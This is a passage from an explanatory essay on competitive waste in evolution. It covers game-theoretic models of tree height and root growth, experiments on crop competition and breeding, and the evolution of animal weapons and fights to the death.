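In all the games above, trees still make seeds at the stable height. The ecologist Caroline Farrior showed how easily the result can be worse in *Competitive optimization models, attempting to understand the diversity of life* (2014). She compared two imaginary stands in which a plant's reproduction is proportional to the light it catches minus its height. Each stand is so large that no single plant noticeably changes the light the others get. In one stand the plants share all the light, while in the other each plant has half its light to itself, because part of its crown stands over its own ground, where a taller stem would only shade its own lower leaves.

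Farrior drew the example as a series of pictures, which the following numbers fit. Every plant in a stand of equal height catches 1 unit of light, and each step up in height uses 0.5 units. When light is fully shared, a mutant one step taller than a stand of height 0 catches 1.2 extra units of light, and a mutant one step taller than a stand of height 0.5 catches 0.8 extra units. When half the light is private, the mutants gain half as much.

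| Plant | Reproduction, light fully shared | Reproduction, half the light private |
|---|---|---|
| Any plant in a stand of height 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mutant of height 0.5 in that stand | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Any plant in a stand of height 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mutant of height 1 in that stand | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Any plant in a stand of height 1 | 0 | never reached |

When light is fully shared, the first mutant makes 1.7 units of seed against its neighbours' 1.0, so its descendants take over. Once all the plants are equally tall, each catches 1 unit of light again but now spends half of it on its stem, so reproduction falls to half the maximum. The next mutant makes 0.8 units of seed against 0.5, and its descendants take over in turn. Every plant then spends all of its light on its stem, and the stand produces no seeds. This is complete dissipation in the sense of the previous section, and Farrior calls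 it a complete tragedy of the commons because the plants are no better off than if they had caught no light.

The stand ends at that point because it has run out of seeds. Selection still favors greater height, since a taller plant would catch more light than the rest, but there are no seeds left for one to grow from.

If neighbours cannot shade half of each plant's light, the first taller mutant still takes over, because it makes 1.1 units against its neighbours' 1.0. Once every plant is that tall, each makes 0.5 units. An even taller mutant makes only 0.4, so it fails, and the race stops with every plant making half the maximum.

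Private light stops the race partway only if extra height also becomes less valuable as the stand grows taller, so that the second step gains less light than the first. If each step gained 1.2 units when shared, half of that would be 0.6, which is more than a tree uses to grow a step, so the half-private race would continue until the stand had no seeds. If each step gained 0.8, half would be 0.4, and the half-private race would never begin.

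### The race in small steps

The same reasoning works when height can increase by any amount. Let each plant in a stand of equal height catch 1 unit of light, and let each unit of height take 1 unit of light to build. A plant of height h then makes 1 − h units of seed when its neighbours are the same height. A plant that grows slightly taller gains light at the rate s·b(h) per unit of extra height, where s is the fraction of the light that the plants share and b(h) is what the rate would be at height h if they shared all of it.

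Suppose b(h) = 3(1 − h), so that extra height wins less as the plants get taller. Taller mutants do better as long as extra height wins more than it costs, and the race stops when the two are equal:

s·3(1 − h) = 1

h = 1 − 1/(3s)

If the plants share all the light, s is 1 and the race stops at a height of 2/3, where each plant makes 1/3 of a unit of seed. If they share half of it, the race stops at 1/3 and each makes 2/3 of a unit. In both stands, the group would do best at a height of zero, where each plant would make a full unit. Halving the shared fraction therefore halves the waste, from 2/3 of a unit of seed per plant to 1/3.

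In the stand with fully shared light, every plant is 2/3 tall and makes 1/3 of a unit of seed. A plant of any other height makes less. A mutant of height 1 gains 1/6 of a unit of light but uses an extra 1/3 on its stem, so it makes only 1/6 of a unit of seed. A mutant of height 1/3 saves 1/3 on its stem but loses 1/2 a unit of light, so it also makes 1/6. The height of 2/3 is therefore an ESS.

If the shared fraction is a third or less, even the first bit of upward growth brings a plant no more light than that growth uses up, and the plants stay at ground level.

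If b is constant at 3, a tree gains as much light from extra height in a tall stand as in a short one. When all the light is shared, each unit of height gains the tree 3 units of light and uses 1, so trees keep growing taller until h reaches 1 and reproduction reaches zero. The same happens when half the light is private, because each unit of height still gains 1.5 units. Trees avoid this loss only when a third or less of the light is shared, because then the race never starts.

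The worst outcome therefore depends on both how much of the light is shared and how the value of extra height changes as the stand grows taller. When half the light is shared, a species could lose a third of its reproduction or all of it, depending on how that value changes.

### What slows the race

Farrior did not think real plants reach the point of producing no seeds. A plant can grow only if it gains more from light, water and nutrients than it uses to capture them. She described several features of plant life that stop the race before that point.

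Her pictures show private access, which depends on how far plants overlap. She thought private access matters much more for leaves than for roots, since the roots of neighbouring plants often grow through the same soil. She was commenting on a soybean model by van Loon and colleagues, which is about leaf area rather than height. Its predictions changed a great deal with the assumed overlap between neighbouring plants' leaves.

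Plants also keep some of their growth when extra light brings diminishing returns. Suppose a plant's share of the light is proportional to its investment relative to the average plant's. If growth is proportional to light, a plant that invests 1 per cent more than its neighbours gets 1 per cent more light and growth. Investing more is then worthwhile until investment uses up all the plants' growth. If growth instead rises with the square root of light, 1 per cent more light brings only half a per cent more growth, and investment stops rising when it equals half of growth. The plants keep the other half because investment rises only until the last bit of light adds as much growth as it takes to catch, and the earlier light added more than that.

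Periods of plenty have a similar effect. Extra roots help a tree take water from its neighbours when the soil is dry, but give it no advantage when there is enough water for every tree. If a forest makes 60 per cent of its growth in dry months and 40 per cent in wet ones, competition for water could use up the growth of the dry months but not that of the wet ones. Farrior's own example comes from *Competition for Water and Light in Closed-Canopy Forests* (Farrior, Dybzinski and colleagues, 2013), which models trees competing for both resources.

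A tree cannot use the same sugar for both wood and roots, so its need for other resources limits its trunk. In simulations by Weng and colleagues, trees on poor soil had less wood because the winning strategy there was to grow more fine roots. These trees are shorter but not necessarily less wasteful, because they may be growing too many roots instead. Experiments with shared soil can test this directly. Farrior adds that plants' life histories and disturbances such as storms can also change how trees compete, and that finding the evolutionarily stable strategy then requires a fuller model of the population.

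These two limits can lead to opposite predictions. If private access limits the race, extra resources make competition more rewarding, and plants invest more in it. In the half-private stand above, doubling both the total light and the light that extra height wins would raise the stable height from 1/3 to 2/3. If diminishing returns limit the race, Farrior expects plants to invest less when resources are added, because plants with plenty of a resource gain little by taking more of it from their neighbours. She and her colleagues found that details of this kind helped to explain how grassland plants responded when experimenters added water and nitrogen.

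### How tall a tree can grow

Even where competition favours greater height, a tree has to get water to its highest leaves. Evaporation from the leaves pulls water up the trunk, and gravity adds about one atmosphere of tension for every 10 metres of height. Koch, Sillett and Jennings (2004), in *The limits to tree height*, studied redwoods in northern California, including the tallest tree then known, at 112.7 metres. From measurements of how the leaves changed with height, they estimated a maximum of 122 to 130 metres for a tree that escapes mechanical damage, similar to the tallest trees on record. Above that, they argued, water stress may keep the leaves from expanding and photosynthesising enough to support further growth, even in moist soil.

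Netting (2009), in *Limitations within “The Limits to Tree Height”*, questioned several of the measurements behind this estimate of the height limit and the claim that embolisms become irreversible at about that height. An embolism can form when tension in the wood is so high that air enters the channels that carry water and blocks them. Koch and Sillett replied in *A response to: Limitations within "The limits to tree height"* that trees take a long time to repair embolisms and usually do so incompletely, so the tension at which the wood fails is a sound basis for an estimate.

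The dispute matters for how far the tallest trees are from their limit, but less for the height of most forests. Water stress reduces leaf productivity gradually, so each extra metre of trunk brings a little less benefit than the one before, as the falling b(h) represents. In the illustration, extra height stops gaining any light at h = 1, but the race stops at h = 2/3 when light is fully shared. A stand should therefore stop growing well before the height at which a tree cannot physically grow taller. The tallest redwood had reached 87 to 92 per cent of the estimated limit, but one exceptional tree is weak evidence of where the stand around it stopped.

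### Stands with more than one height

Most of these models predict one height for the whole stand, but most real vegetation is a mixture of heights. Only one of the 14 models Falster and Westoby reviewed predicted that plants of different heights would coexist. They suggested that models should take more account of how light varies from place to place and how long it has been since the last disturbance. For example, when a storm opens a gap in a forest, a short, fast-growing species can produce seeds before taller trees shade it.

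Iwasa and colleagues found that trees of different heights can coexist without disturbance if their crowns are thin enough. Tall and short trees then have equal fitness, because the short ones catch less light but also devote fewer resources to wood. Pronk, Schieving and colleagues found in *Plants that differ in height investment can coexist* that uneven spacing can also allow different heights to coexist. Some short trees in a forest may be following the same strategy as the tall ones but have failed to reach the canopy. In the model by Fransson and colleagues, a tree that expands its crown too far before growing upward gets trapped below the canopy.

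Most height games assume that every plant competes against the average of the whole population, but a stable height may not exist when plants compete only with their neighbours. Xiao, Chen and Wang (2007), in *Does the ESS height of plant population still exist*, simulated this local competition and found no ESS height. When the whole population grew to the height that was stable in earlier games, plants with a shorter growth strategy could invade. This is probably because a short plant sometimes has small or distant neighbours and gets enough light without growing a tall stem.

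This result weakens the claim that a forest should converge on one height, but the simulated plants still grow upward because of their neighbours. It also suggests that models using the population's average height may overestimate how tall plants should be, and so how much they waste. Morris and colleagues describe an effect that could instead favour taller plants when each has only a few neighbours. A tall plant reduces the reproduction of the plants it shades, which raises its relative fitness even if the extra light doesn't make up for the resources its stem uses. In a large stand, that benefit goes almost entirely to other plants.

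Plants also adjust their growth to their neighbours during their lifetimes. Nagashima and Hikosaka grew potted *Chenopodium album*, a common weed, outdoors in a dense stand and raised or lowered some of the pots. Botany One's *Height growth regulation in a crowded stand* reports that the raised plants slowed their upward growth until they were about as tall as their neighbours, even though staying taller would have brought more light. Moving the pots also changed stem thickness, which suggests that plants give up some height for stability. Xiao and colleagues likewise argued that models should treat height as each plant's response to its own neighbours. Such a plant can save wood when its neighbours are short, but in a crowded stand it still has to grow as tall as they do.

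## Root and crop experiments that test the cost of rivalry

With potted plants and crops, ecologists can measure waste by removing the rivalry and weighing the seeds, instead of estimating it from a model. One method is to take away a plant's neighbours and see whether it then grows fewer roots and makes more seed. This detects only the waste that depends on having neighbours. A species that has evolved to grow too many roots regardless of neighbours wastes as much alone as in a crowd. The other method is to keep the crowd but shrink the organ the plants compete with in every plant at once, by cutting leaves or breeding for shorter stems. This can reveal both kinds of waste, though it may also remove something the plants need.

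### Soybeans in shared soil

Gersani, Brown and colleagues (2001), in *Tragedy of the commons as a result of root competition*, grew soybeans in a glasshouse. Some plants, the "owners", each had soil to themselves. Others grew in pairs, and each pair shared twice the space and nutrients. Every plant therefore had the same resources on average, but a sharer could also take nutrients that its partner would otherwise have absorbed.

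The sharers grew 85 per cent more root than the owners and made less seed:

| | Owners | Sharers |
|---|---|---|
| Pods per plant | 8.70 | 7.66 |
| Seeds per pod | 1.87 | 1.72 |
| Weight of one seed | 0.205 g | 0.195 g |
| Seed per plant (the three multiplied) | 3.3 g | 2.6 g |

Owners made 30 per cent more seed than sharers. Plants in both groups weighed about the same in total, but the sharers had put more of that weight into roots.

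Gersani and colleagues had predicted this from a game. Suppose the roots in a patch of soil absorb H(x) nutrients in total, where x is the total amount of root, and H rises more and more slowly as roots are added. When a plant owns its soil, an extra unit of root gains it only H′(x), the increase in the total, because the new root absorbs some nutrients that the plant's other roots would have taken. When N plants share the soil equally, an extra unit of root gains one of them:

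(1/N)·H′(x) + (1 − 1/N)·H(x)/x

The second term contains the average uptake per unit of root, which is higher than H′(x). It appears because a new root takes some of its uptake from the neighbours' share. With two plants, the gain from a new root is halfway between this average and H′(x), so a sharer keeps growing roots after an owner would have stopped.

Cabal (2022), in *Root tragedy of the commons*, worked through the game with values that reproduce the original curves. A plant grows 2.62 units of root alone, 3.02 when sharing with one other plant, and 3.40 when sharing with nine. The equations give a net gain per plant that is 2 per cent lower in pairs than for lone plants, and 8 per cent lower in groups of ten. Cabal prints losses of 31 and 40 per cent, which do not follow from his equations. The game predicts the direction of the soybean result, but with these values each plant in a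 pair grows only 15 per cent more root than a lone plant, compared with 85 per cent more in the experiment.

### The dispute over soil volume

Each sharer also had twice as much soal to grow into, and a plant may grow more roots simply because it has more room. *Corrections for rooting volume and plant size* (2015) reports an experiment in which peas grew with and without a neighbour in a range of soil volumes, with the same amount of nutrients for each plant. A neighbour reduced root mass by 21 per cent. Doubling the soil volume increased root mass by 22 per cent and reduced the share of growth that went into reproduction. A larger volume alone can therefore produce the pattern that Gersani and colleagues attributed to rivalry. But the increase in peas was much smaller than the 85 per cent increase in soybeans, and the nutrients were more dilute in larger pots.

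Semchenko, Hutchings and John (2007), in *Challenging the tragedy of the commons in root competition*, grew pairs of oats in pots with a plastic partition, a mesh partition or none. They added activated carbon, which soaks up substances that roots release, to half the treatments. Plants did equally well with and without root competition, so there was no tragedy of the commons. The partitions slowed root growth, and the researchers thought this was because a plant's own root substances inhibit it in a small space. When carbon removed those substances, the partitioned plants did better than those sharing soil. The researchers attributed this difference to the sharing plants placing their roots poorly in the larger volume.

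Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, tried to hold soil volume and nutrients constant. They planted two seedlings in each pot, with 4.5 litres of soil on either side of a divider. The divider was either plastic film, which let nothing through, or nylon mesh, which stopped roots but let water and nutrients pass. With 12 pairs in each treatment, soybeans had the same root and seed mass behind either divider. Sunflowers next to a mesh grew smaller and put less into their flower heads, but did not grow extra roots. Chemicals from the neighbour's roots may have stunted them.

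Cabal objects that the mesh removes the competition being tested. Two similar plants use up the nutrients on their own sides at the same rate, so no difference in concentration drives nutrients from one side to the other. On this view, Chen's experiment showed only that soybeans do not react to chemical signs of a neighbour. Chen and colleagues had checked that water and salts crossed the mesh, but they accept that diffusion is slow and that the plants may have only partly shared their resources.

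Cabal also defends the original design. The owners show how much root is best for a given amount of soil, and two sharers with twice the soil could have matched their seed output by growing the same amount of root each. Instead, the sharers grew more root and made less seed. The lost seed is a fair measure of how much sharing harmed the plants, but it does not show that taking nutrients from a neighbour was the cause, since a lone plant in the doubled volume might have lost seed too. Experimenters cannot give a lone plant that much soil without either diluting its nutrients or giving it more of them, which is why the dispute has lasted so long.

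Experiments on pea, the best-studied species, give little support to either side. Mobley, Kruse and McNickle (2022), in *Pisum sativum has no competitive responses to neighbors*, ran five pea experiments between 2013 and 2018, each time bringing the conditions closer to those in published work, and could not reproduce any earlier result. They then combined these with published owner-and-sharer trials, giving 18 experiments and 254 replicates in total. The average effect of sharing on root mass was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.61 to 0.58. They concluded that the conflicting pea results came from chance in small samples.

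Mobley and colleagues also argue that a null result rules out effects of both neighbours and volume. This does not follow, because the two effects could cancel. They nearly cancel in the 2015 pea figures, where 0.79 × 1.22 is 0.96, a net change of 4 per cent.

Chen and colleagues list oats, wild pansy, big bluestem and field mustard as species whose roots follow nutrients regardless of neighbours. For pea, common bean and soybean, some experiments found excess roots and others did not. The distance between plants may explain some of the disagreement. In a newer model, described in Cosmos' *The underground life of plants*, a plant with a neighbour on one side grows shorter roots on that side and more roots directly beneath its own stem. Roots far from the stem benefit the plant less because it has to transport the nutrients further. Plants can therefore avoid each other's soil and still grow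 too many roots near their stems if they stand very close together.

### Surplus leaves

Leaves raise the same problem as roots, because a plant that adds leaves takes some of the light its neighbours would have caught. *Optimal Photosynthetic Characteristics of Individual Plants in Vegetation Stands* (Anten, 2004) reviewed studies comparing the leaf area of real stands with the leaf area that would maximise the whole stand's photosynthesis. The real stands consistently had more leaf area, and their estimated photosynthesis was 2 to 20 per cent below the maximum. A plant that spreads a limited supply of nitrogen over more leaf area lowers what each leaf can produce, but it still gains at its neighbours' expense.

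van Loon, Schieving and colleagues (2014), in *How light competition between plants affects their response to climate change*, built the soybean model on which Farrior commented. It simulates a canopy under raised carbon dioxide, with or without competition between neighbouring plants for light. With competition, the best response for a plant shifted towards a larger leaf area and leaf pores that let less water out. The researchers compared their predictions with open-air trials, in which experimenters release carbon dioxide over a growing crop. Only the version with competition predicted changes in leaf area well within the observed range. This supports the view that soybeans grow leaves partly to compete, but indirectly, because a model without competition could also have missed for other reasons.

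The doctoral thesis that followed, *How light competition between plants affects trait optimization and vegetation-atmosphere feedbacks* (van Loon, 2016), adds an experiment on plants from places with naturally high carbon dioxide and plants from ordinary air. The change in carbon dioxide favoured the more competitive genotypes over the ones that performed best.

A team led by the crop scientist Steve Long measured the waste more directly by removing leaves. The team first simulated thousands of combinations of leaf structure and growing conditions, and the results suggested that soybeans produce far too many leaves (Lancaster University, 2016). In a field in Illinois, the researchers then cut off every third emerging leaf by hand. The cut plants were 8 per cent more productive than uncut ones, both in today's air and at the carbon dioxide level expected for 2050. The crop had been growing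 extra leaves instead of seeds, and its upper leaves were shading its lower ones.

Long suggested that soybean's wild ancestors needed the extra leaves to shade out competitors and as a reserve in case herbivores ate some. The 8 per cent may therefore include losses from guarding against insects as well as from rivalry.

### Breeding weak competitors

The agronomist Colin Donald proposed in 1968 that breeders should design crops to compete weakly. He called a plant designed this way an ideotype, and his ideal wheat had a short, strong stem and a few small, upright leaves. In a field sown with one variety, a plant that takes light from its neighbour reduces the neighbour's contribution to the same harvest. But a breeder who picks the largest plants from a mixed plot tends to pick the best competitors. To find weak competitors that yield well, the breeder has to grow each variety in its own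 plot and compare whole plots, which is a form of selection among groups. Cabal credits Donald's idea with inspiring the first game-theoretic model of root growth.

Dwarf wheat is the best-known example of breeders reducing competition for height among crop plants. Tamang, Bernard and colleagues (2025) note in *Bigger is not always better* that the Green Revolution raised yields partly by making crops shorter and changing the angle of their leaves. Short wheat does well only because farmers sow it with other short wheat, which does not shade it.

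A shorter stem raises yield by leaving more sugar for grain and by keeping the plant upright when large amounts of fertiliser make the ears heavy. Only the first gain comes from reducing the waste that height games describe. The second also depends on how much fertiliser the farmer uses, and wild grasses never had to support ears that heavy.

Short wheat can outyield tall wheat both because it grows less stem and because it is less likely to fall over. Suppose, in an invented example, that a tall and a short wheat each grow 16 tonnes per hectare above ground, and that the tall one puts 35 per cent into grain and the short one 45 per cent. If both stay upright, they yield 5.6 and 7.2 tonnes, and the difference of 1.6 tonnes comes from growing less stem. If the tall crop falls over and loses a quarter of its grain, it yields 4.2 tonnes. The difference is then 3 tonnes, of which 1.4 come from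 staying upright. On poor soil, where both crops grow 8 tonnes and neither falls, the short wheat yields 0.8 tonnes more, all of it from growing less stem. A field trial can separate the two effects by holding up both crops with netting. Without netting, a comparison of tall and dwarf wheat under heavy fertiliser overstates how much grain is lost to growing taller stems.

Tamang and colleagues tried to breed soybeans with fewer surplus leaves. They crossed a gene for narrow leaves into a high-yielding variety to produce 204 closely related lines, some broad-leaved and some narrow-leaved, and grew them at two sites and two row spacings. The narrow-leaved lines had 13 per cent less peak leaf area but yielded about the same, 5,756 kilograms per hectare against 5,801. The crop could do without those leaves, but growing fewer of them did not increase the harvest. Yield was highest at a leaf area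 index of 9 to 11, depending on the conditions, whereas earlier studies had put the best value between 3.5 and 6.5. A variety with surplus leaves in one field may have about the right number in another, so Long's 8 per cent is not a general figure for soybeans.

*Mixing varieties mitigates early root competition in wheat* compared 36 varieties of durum wheat grown in pure stands with 54 two-variety mixtures. When water and nutrients were scarce, the mixtures grew less than expected from the pure stands. The researchers' explanation was that varieties with large root systems grew less in mixtures because they faced weaker competitors there. They propose breeding for smaller root area. But the experiment used young plants, so it does not show whether reducing this competitive growth would increase grain yield.

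### Growing tall only in a crowd

Plants adjust their height to their neighbours, as the weeds in Nagashima and Hikosaka's experiment did, and one cue they use is the colour of the light. Leaves absorb red light but reflect much of the far-red light, which is next to red in the spectrum, so light near other plants contains relatively little red. Plants detect this change with a pigment called phytochrome, and many respond by growing longer, thinner stems. Because neighbours reflect far-red light sideways, a plant can start growing taller before they shade it. Anten cites a 1996 experiment by Dudley and Schmitt in which taller plants had higher fitness in crowded stands and shorter ones did better in sparse stands.

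In the made-up forest, growing tall only when crowded halves the waste. Suppose half of all seedlings land in a crowd, where every tree grows tall and makes 6 seeds, and half land in the open, where a tree makes 10 seeds if it stays short and 6 if it grows tall. A tree that always grows tall averages 6 seeds, while one that grows tall only in a crowd averages 8, so the flexible strategy spreads. Crops gain little from this flexibility because farmers sow them densely, and the plants then trigger one another to grow taller even though none can gain by it.

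Crowding does not always make plants grow more. *Environmental strigolactone drives early growth responses to neighboring plants and soil volume* compared peas grown singly and in fours in the same amount of soil. A lone plant grew about 2.3 times as much shoot as each of the four, and about three times as many branches. Part of the difference came from each crowded plant having less soil, but the peas also responded to strigolactones, hormones that roots release into the soil. A plant that detects neighbours this way can hold back its growth, whereas one that detects them by their far-red light grows taller.

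Growing taller can also leave a plant less able to defend itself. In *Optimal plant defence under competition for light and nutrients*, de Vries, Evers and colleagues (2020) simulated 75 generations of selection on populations of 100 plants. Each plant had its own fixed way of dividing growth between leaves, stem, roots and chemical defences against insects. Selection favoured more stem and less root at 16 plants per square metre than at one. When nitrogen was plentiful and the plants competed mainly for light, they also evolved weaker defences. When both light and nitrogen were scarce, they evolved stronger defences, because leaves that insects ate were harder to replace. Real plants make part of the shift from defence to stem growth within their lifetimes, because the low proportion of red light that triggers stem growth also weakens defences against insects.

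## Animal weapons and fights to the death

A plant that outgrows its neighbours takes light from all of them at once. A male dung beetle guarding a tunnel fights one rival at a time, and if he loses he may not mate at all. The evolutionary biologist Douglas Emlen, who studies these beetles, argues that extreme weapons evolve when three conditions hold together. Wogsland (2022), in *Animal Weapons*, a review of Emlen's book of that name, lists them:

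- males compete for females;
- females need a scarce resource that a male can profitably defend;
- males defend it in duels.

Males usually compete harder than females because one male can father the young of many females, leaving other males with none. In jacanas, a family of wading birds, it is the females that fight each other and have spikes. A male can defend a tunnel by blocking its mouth, but he can't keep rivals off an open field.

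Duels matter because they make strength count for more. Only one rival at a time can reach a beetle in a tunnel, so a beetle slightly stronger than each of his rivals can beat them one after another. In the open, another male can reach the female while the two strongest are fighting. In the contest formula used earlier, duels raise the exponent r, which measures decisiveness.

In *The Evolution of Animal Weapons*, Emlen (2008) describes a comparison of 45 genera of dung beetles that he made with Keith Philips. Large horns had evolved only in lineages that dig tunnels. Two lineages later lost their horns, and both had given up tunnelling. Their males fight above ground while rolling balls of dung. The comparison supports the argument as a whole, but a tunnel both makes a female easy to guard and forces rivals to come one at a time, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two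 conditions.

Stag beetles show that confined spaces do not always favour big weapons. In the species with the largest mandibles, males fight on open tree trunks over the sap flows where females feed. In species with small mandibles, males generally wait for females inside hollow trees or under logs. One species, *Perisognathus angularis*, seems to have moved its contests from sap flows to hollow trees, and its mandibles became smaller. Emlen suggests that stag beetles may need both a small resource to guard and enough room to use long mandibles.

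### What weapons cost

Male fiddler crabs carry the heaviest weapons on record for their size. In some species the large claw makes up half of the male's weight. Male harlequin beetles have forelegs that can span more than 30 centimetres, three times the length of the body. Deer shed their antlers and grow new ones every year.

In dung beetles, growing a horn can also reduce the size of the eyes, antennae or wings, depending on where on the body the horn grows. Emlen and his colleagues found that these trade-offs explained the differences in horns between species better than the other factors they examined.

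These figures measure weight and organ size, while the models in earlier sections measure lost reproduction. A claw that makes up half of a crab's weight need not use half of the resources the crab spends over its lifetime, since the tissue may need little upkeep. The claw could also reduce reproduction more than its weight suggests if it slows the crab when a bird attacks.

Emlen reports comparisons of hoofed mammals that support Parker's prediction of larger weapons where fewer males hold the available females. When the ancestors of many deer and antelope moved from forest into open grassland, they formed larger groups, and one male could guard several females. Tim Caro and colleagues found that changes in weapon size and shape were associated with mating system and group size in both the deer and the cattle families. Jakob Bro-Jørgensen found that the intensity of sexual selection predicted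 males' weapon size in the cattle family, which includes antelope and sheep. As Emlen describes them, these studies do not show whether weapons stop growing once harems are large, as the contest formula suggests they should.

### Why most contests end early

Two stags with large antlers could badly injure each other, but most contests between well-armed males end before either is seriously hurt. An animal that can tell it would lose does better to leave, because staying would risk injury for no gain. Its opponent also benefits from a quick end. This works only if the animals can judge each other's strength, which large weapons make easier.

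Weapon size is a good guide to a male's strength because weak males lack the resources to grow large weapons. Emlen reports that weapons are nearly always the most variable structures on an animal's body, and that their growth depends heavily on food and parasites. Males in good condition put proportionally more resources into them. The geneticist Ronald Fisher pointed out in 1930 that a small male with an oversized weapon would gain little, because rivals would keep challenging him and soon discover that he was weak.

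If animals judge each other in this way, fights should escalate mainly between close matches. Researchers have found this pattern in crabs, shrimps, leaf-footed bugs, antlered flies and deer, among others. Assessment may also explain why the most elaborate weapons rarely do much damage, while many wasps and spiders with unimpressive weapons regularly injure each other. In deer, the cattle family and two groups of dinosaurs, the earliest weapons were small and dangerous, such as fangs or short sharp horns, and later ones were larger and used more for display. Emlen thinks assessment may have driven this change, and proposes testing this by checking whether species with more elaborate weapons settle more contests without a fight.

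Assessment reduces injuries, but it does not save the resources males put into weapons, which they have already grown by the time they meet. It may even lead males to put more into weapons. If the male with slightly smaller antlers walks away, he gives up the chance of winning a fight by luck. That makes the contest more decisive, so males commit a larger share of their budgets.

Animals can still bluff with signals that are easy to produce. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams, *American Scientist*, 1998) describes mantis shrimps that live in cavities in coral rubble. A shrimp that has just moulted cannot fight, yet it threatens intruders more often than a shrimp between moults, and often drives off much stronger ones. In their model, a threat carries no penalty unless the opponent attacks, in which case it exposes the shrimp to worse injury. At the evolutionarily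 stable strategy (ESS), the strongest and weakest residents threaten and those in between do not. The weakest gain most from threatening because they have no other way to keep a cavity. A beetle cannot bluff as easily with a horn, because it has to grow the horn before any rival appears.

A stronger animal can win without its opponent judging it to be stronger. In contests that Jim Marden staged between male damselflies, the fatter male won 86 per cent of the time, even though a damselfly stores its fat inside its body, where a rival can't see it. Mesterton-Gibbons, Marden and Lee Dugatkin modelled contests in which each male knows only his own reserves and leaves after using a set share of them. In their model, the thinner male always gives up first.

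If the males assess each other, contests between unequal males should be shorter, whereas in the model the length depends on the loser's reserves. In contests lasting over 500 seconds, the difference between the males explained 14 per cent of the variation in length, and the loser's reserves 29 per cent. Mesterton-Gibbons and Adams call this inconclusive. At the ESS in their model, each male is prepared to use at least half of his fat on one contest, so animals can commit a large share of their reserves without large weapons.

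### When a fight to the death pays

Suppose two evenly matched animals want the same prize, which would add V offspring to the winner's total. An animal that retreats can expect F offspring over the rest of its life. If neither retreats, they fight until one dies. The winner gets V and keeps its future, while the loser gets nothing:

expected offspring from fighting = ½·(V + F) + ½·0 = (V + F)/2

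expected offspring from retreating = F

A fight to the death at even odds is worthwhile when (V + F)/2 > F, which simplifies to V > F. The prize (V) must be worth more than everything else the animal could still achieve (F).

If the animal wins with probability p, fighting gives p(V + F), so the prize must be larger than F(1 − p)/p:

| Chance of winning | Smallest prize worth a fight to the death |
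|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 × F |
| 50% | F |
| 25% | 3 × F |
| 10% | 9 × F |

These figures are for an opponent that never retreats. Fighting is more attractive against an opponent that might back down, so when V is greater than F, an evenly matched animal does best to fight whatever the other does. Always fighting is then an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

This is a special case of a result in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976). Each animal in the model either escalates until it wins or is injured, or displays and retreats if its opponent escalates. If the prize V is greater than the loss from injury D, every animal escalates. If V is smaller, the ESS is to escalate with probability V/D. When the injury is death, D equals F.

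Some animals therefore die even when the prize is worth less than their future. If the prize (V) is worth 1 and an animal's future (F) is worth 4, each animal escalates a quarter of the time, and both escalate in one contest out of 16. If every animal held back, a mutant that escalated would win every prize without a fight, so universal restraint would not be stable.

Maynard Smith and Parker also modelled contests in which the risk rises gradually and each animal chooses how far to go. With the same values, their solution implies that one contest in four ends in a death. Since each death means a loss of 4 offspring, the average loss is 1 offspring, which equals the whole prize, compared with a quarter of the prize in the all-or-nothing version.

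When V is greater than F, every all-or-nothing contest between equals ends in a death. The two animals together lose F, which is a share F/V of the prize's value. This share shrinks as the prize grows, so animals can risk their lives in a fight while wasting little of the prize's value, as the two ageing males in the earlier example do.

Real animals can learn during a fight that they are losing and leave. Enquist and Leimar added this possibility in *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990), which models a contest as a sequence in which the animals assess each other and either may give up or be killed. They found that an important factor is the balance between the value of the contested resource and the value of the future, the same two quantities as in the simple condition.

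Under the simple condition, an animal facing a rival that will not retreat should give up roughly when its chance of winning falls below F/(V + F), where V is the value of the prize and F is the value of the animal's future. If the prize is worth three times its future, it should leave when its chance drops below 25 per cent. If the prize is worth 99 times its future, the threshold is 1 per cent. An animal with no future should never leave, so knowing its opponent's strength is useless because it would not change what the animal does. Moore (2008) cites Enquist and Leimar for a similar prediction, that animals will fight without assessing their opponents when they run high risks for resources of great reproductive value.

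### Wasps that fight inside figs

In many species of fig wasp, some males are wingless and have enlarged heads and big mandibles. Emlen reports that such males, which also occur in some bees, ants and parasitic wasps, fight to the death over females emerging in the nest where they all grew up. Other males of the same species have wings and leave. Emlen's sources include a 2001 study by Bean and Cook of lethal combat in *Sycoscapter australis*, a non-pollinating fig wasp.

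A wingless male fig wasp can't fly to another fig, so he can mate only with females in the fig where he hatched. Suppose two males share a fig with 20 females, and a male who gives way will mate with 5 while the other mates with 15. If they fight to the death at even odds, the winner mates with all 20, so each male can expect 10 matings on average, which is better than giving way. If a male who gives way would still mate with 10, fighting is no better than sharing.

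A male gains less from killing a rival when there are more rivals. If ten males share 20 females equally, each gets 2. A male who kills a rival raises his own share only to 2.2, because the other eight survivors also benefit. In a crowded fig, a lethal fight is therefore worthwhile only if it also wins the male the particular females in dispute.

As the condition predicts, winged males, which can mate elsewhere, leave, while wingless males stay and fight. But winglessness is itself a product of selection. Males may have evolved to fight because they had few chances of mating elsewhere, or they may have lost the ability to leave because fighting at home was already more successful, and each change would favour the other.

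### Why animals without territories ignore ownership

An animal's future can also be poor because of how the rest of the population behaves. Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the convention of giving way to owners is stable when a defeat does an animal more harm than the prize does it good. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, accepted the mathematics but pointed out that V and F are not fixed, because both depend on whether the population respects ownership.

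If animals respect ownership, a new owner will probably keep its territory for a long time, so winning one is worth more. But an animal without a territory can get one only by finding it empty. When empty territories are rare, such an animal can expect almost no offspring, so it loses little by dying in a fight. Respect for ownership thus raises the value of winning (V) and lowers the expected future offspring of the animals it excludes (F), until those animals do better to attack.

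Suppose an animal that holds a territory for life can expect 10 offspring and an animal without one has none. An intruder that always retreats has a 5 per cent chance of finding an empty territory, so it can expect 0.5 offspring. If it attacks an owner and has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, it can expect 1, so it does better to attack, although it will probably die. In this example, an intruder should attack whenever its chance of winning is greater than its chance of finding an empty territory.

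The same comparison applies to owners. If 60 per cent of animals that search find an empty territory, neither the owner nor an evenly matched intruder should risk its life, because leaving gives a better chance of getting a territory than fighting.

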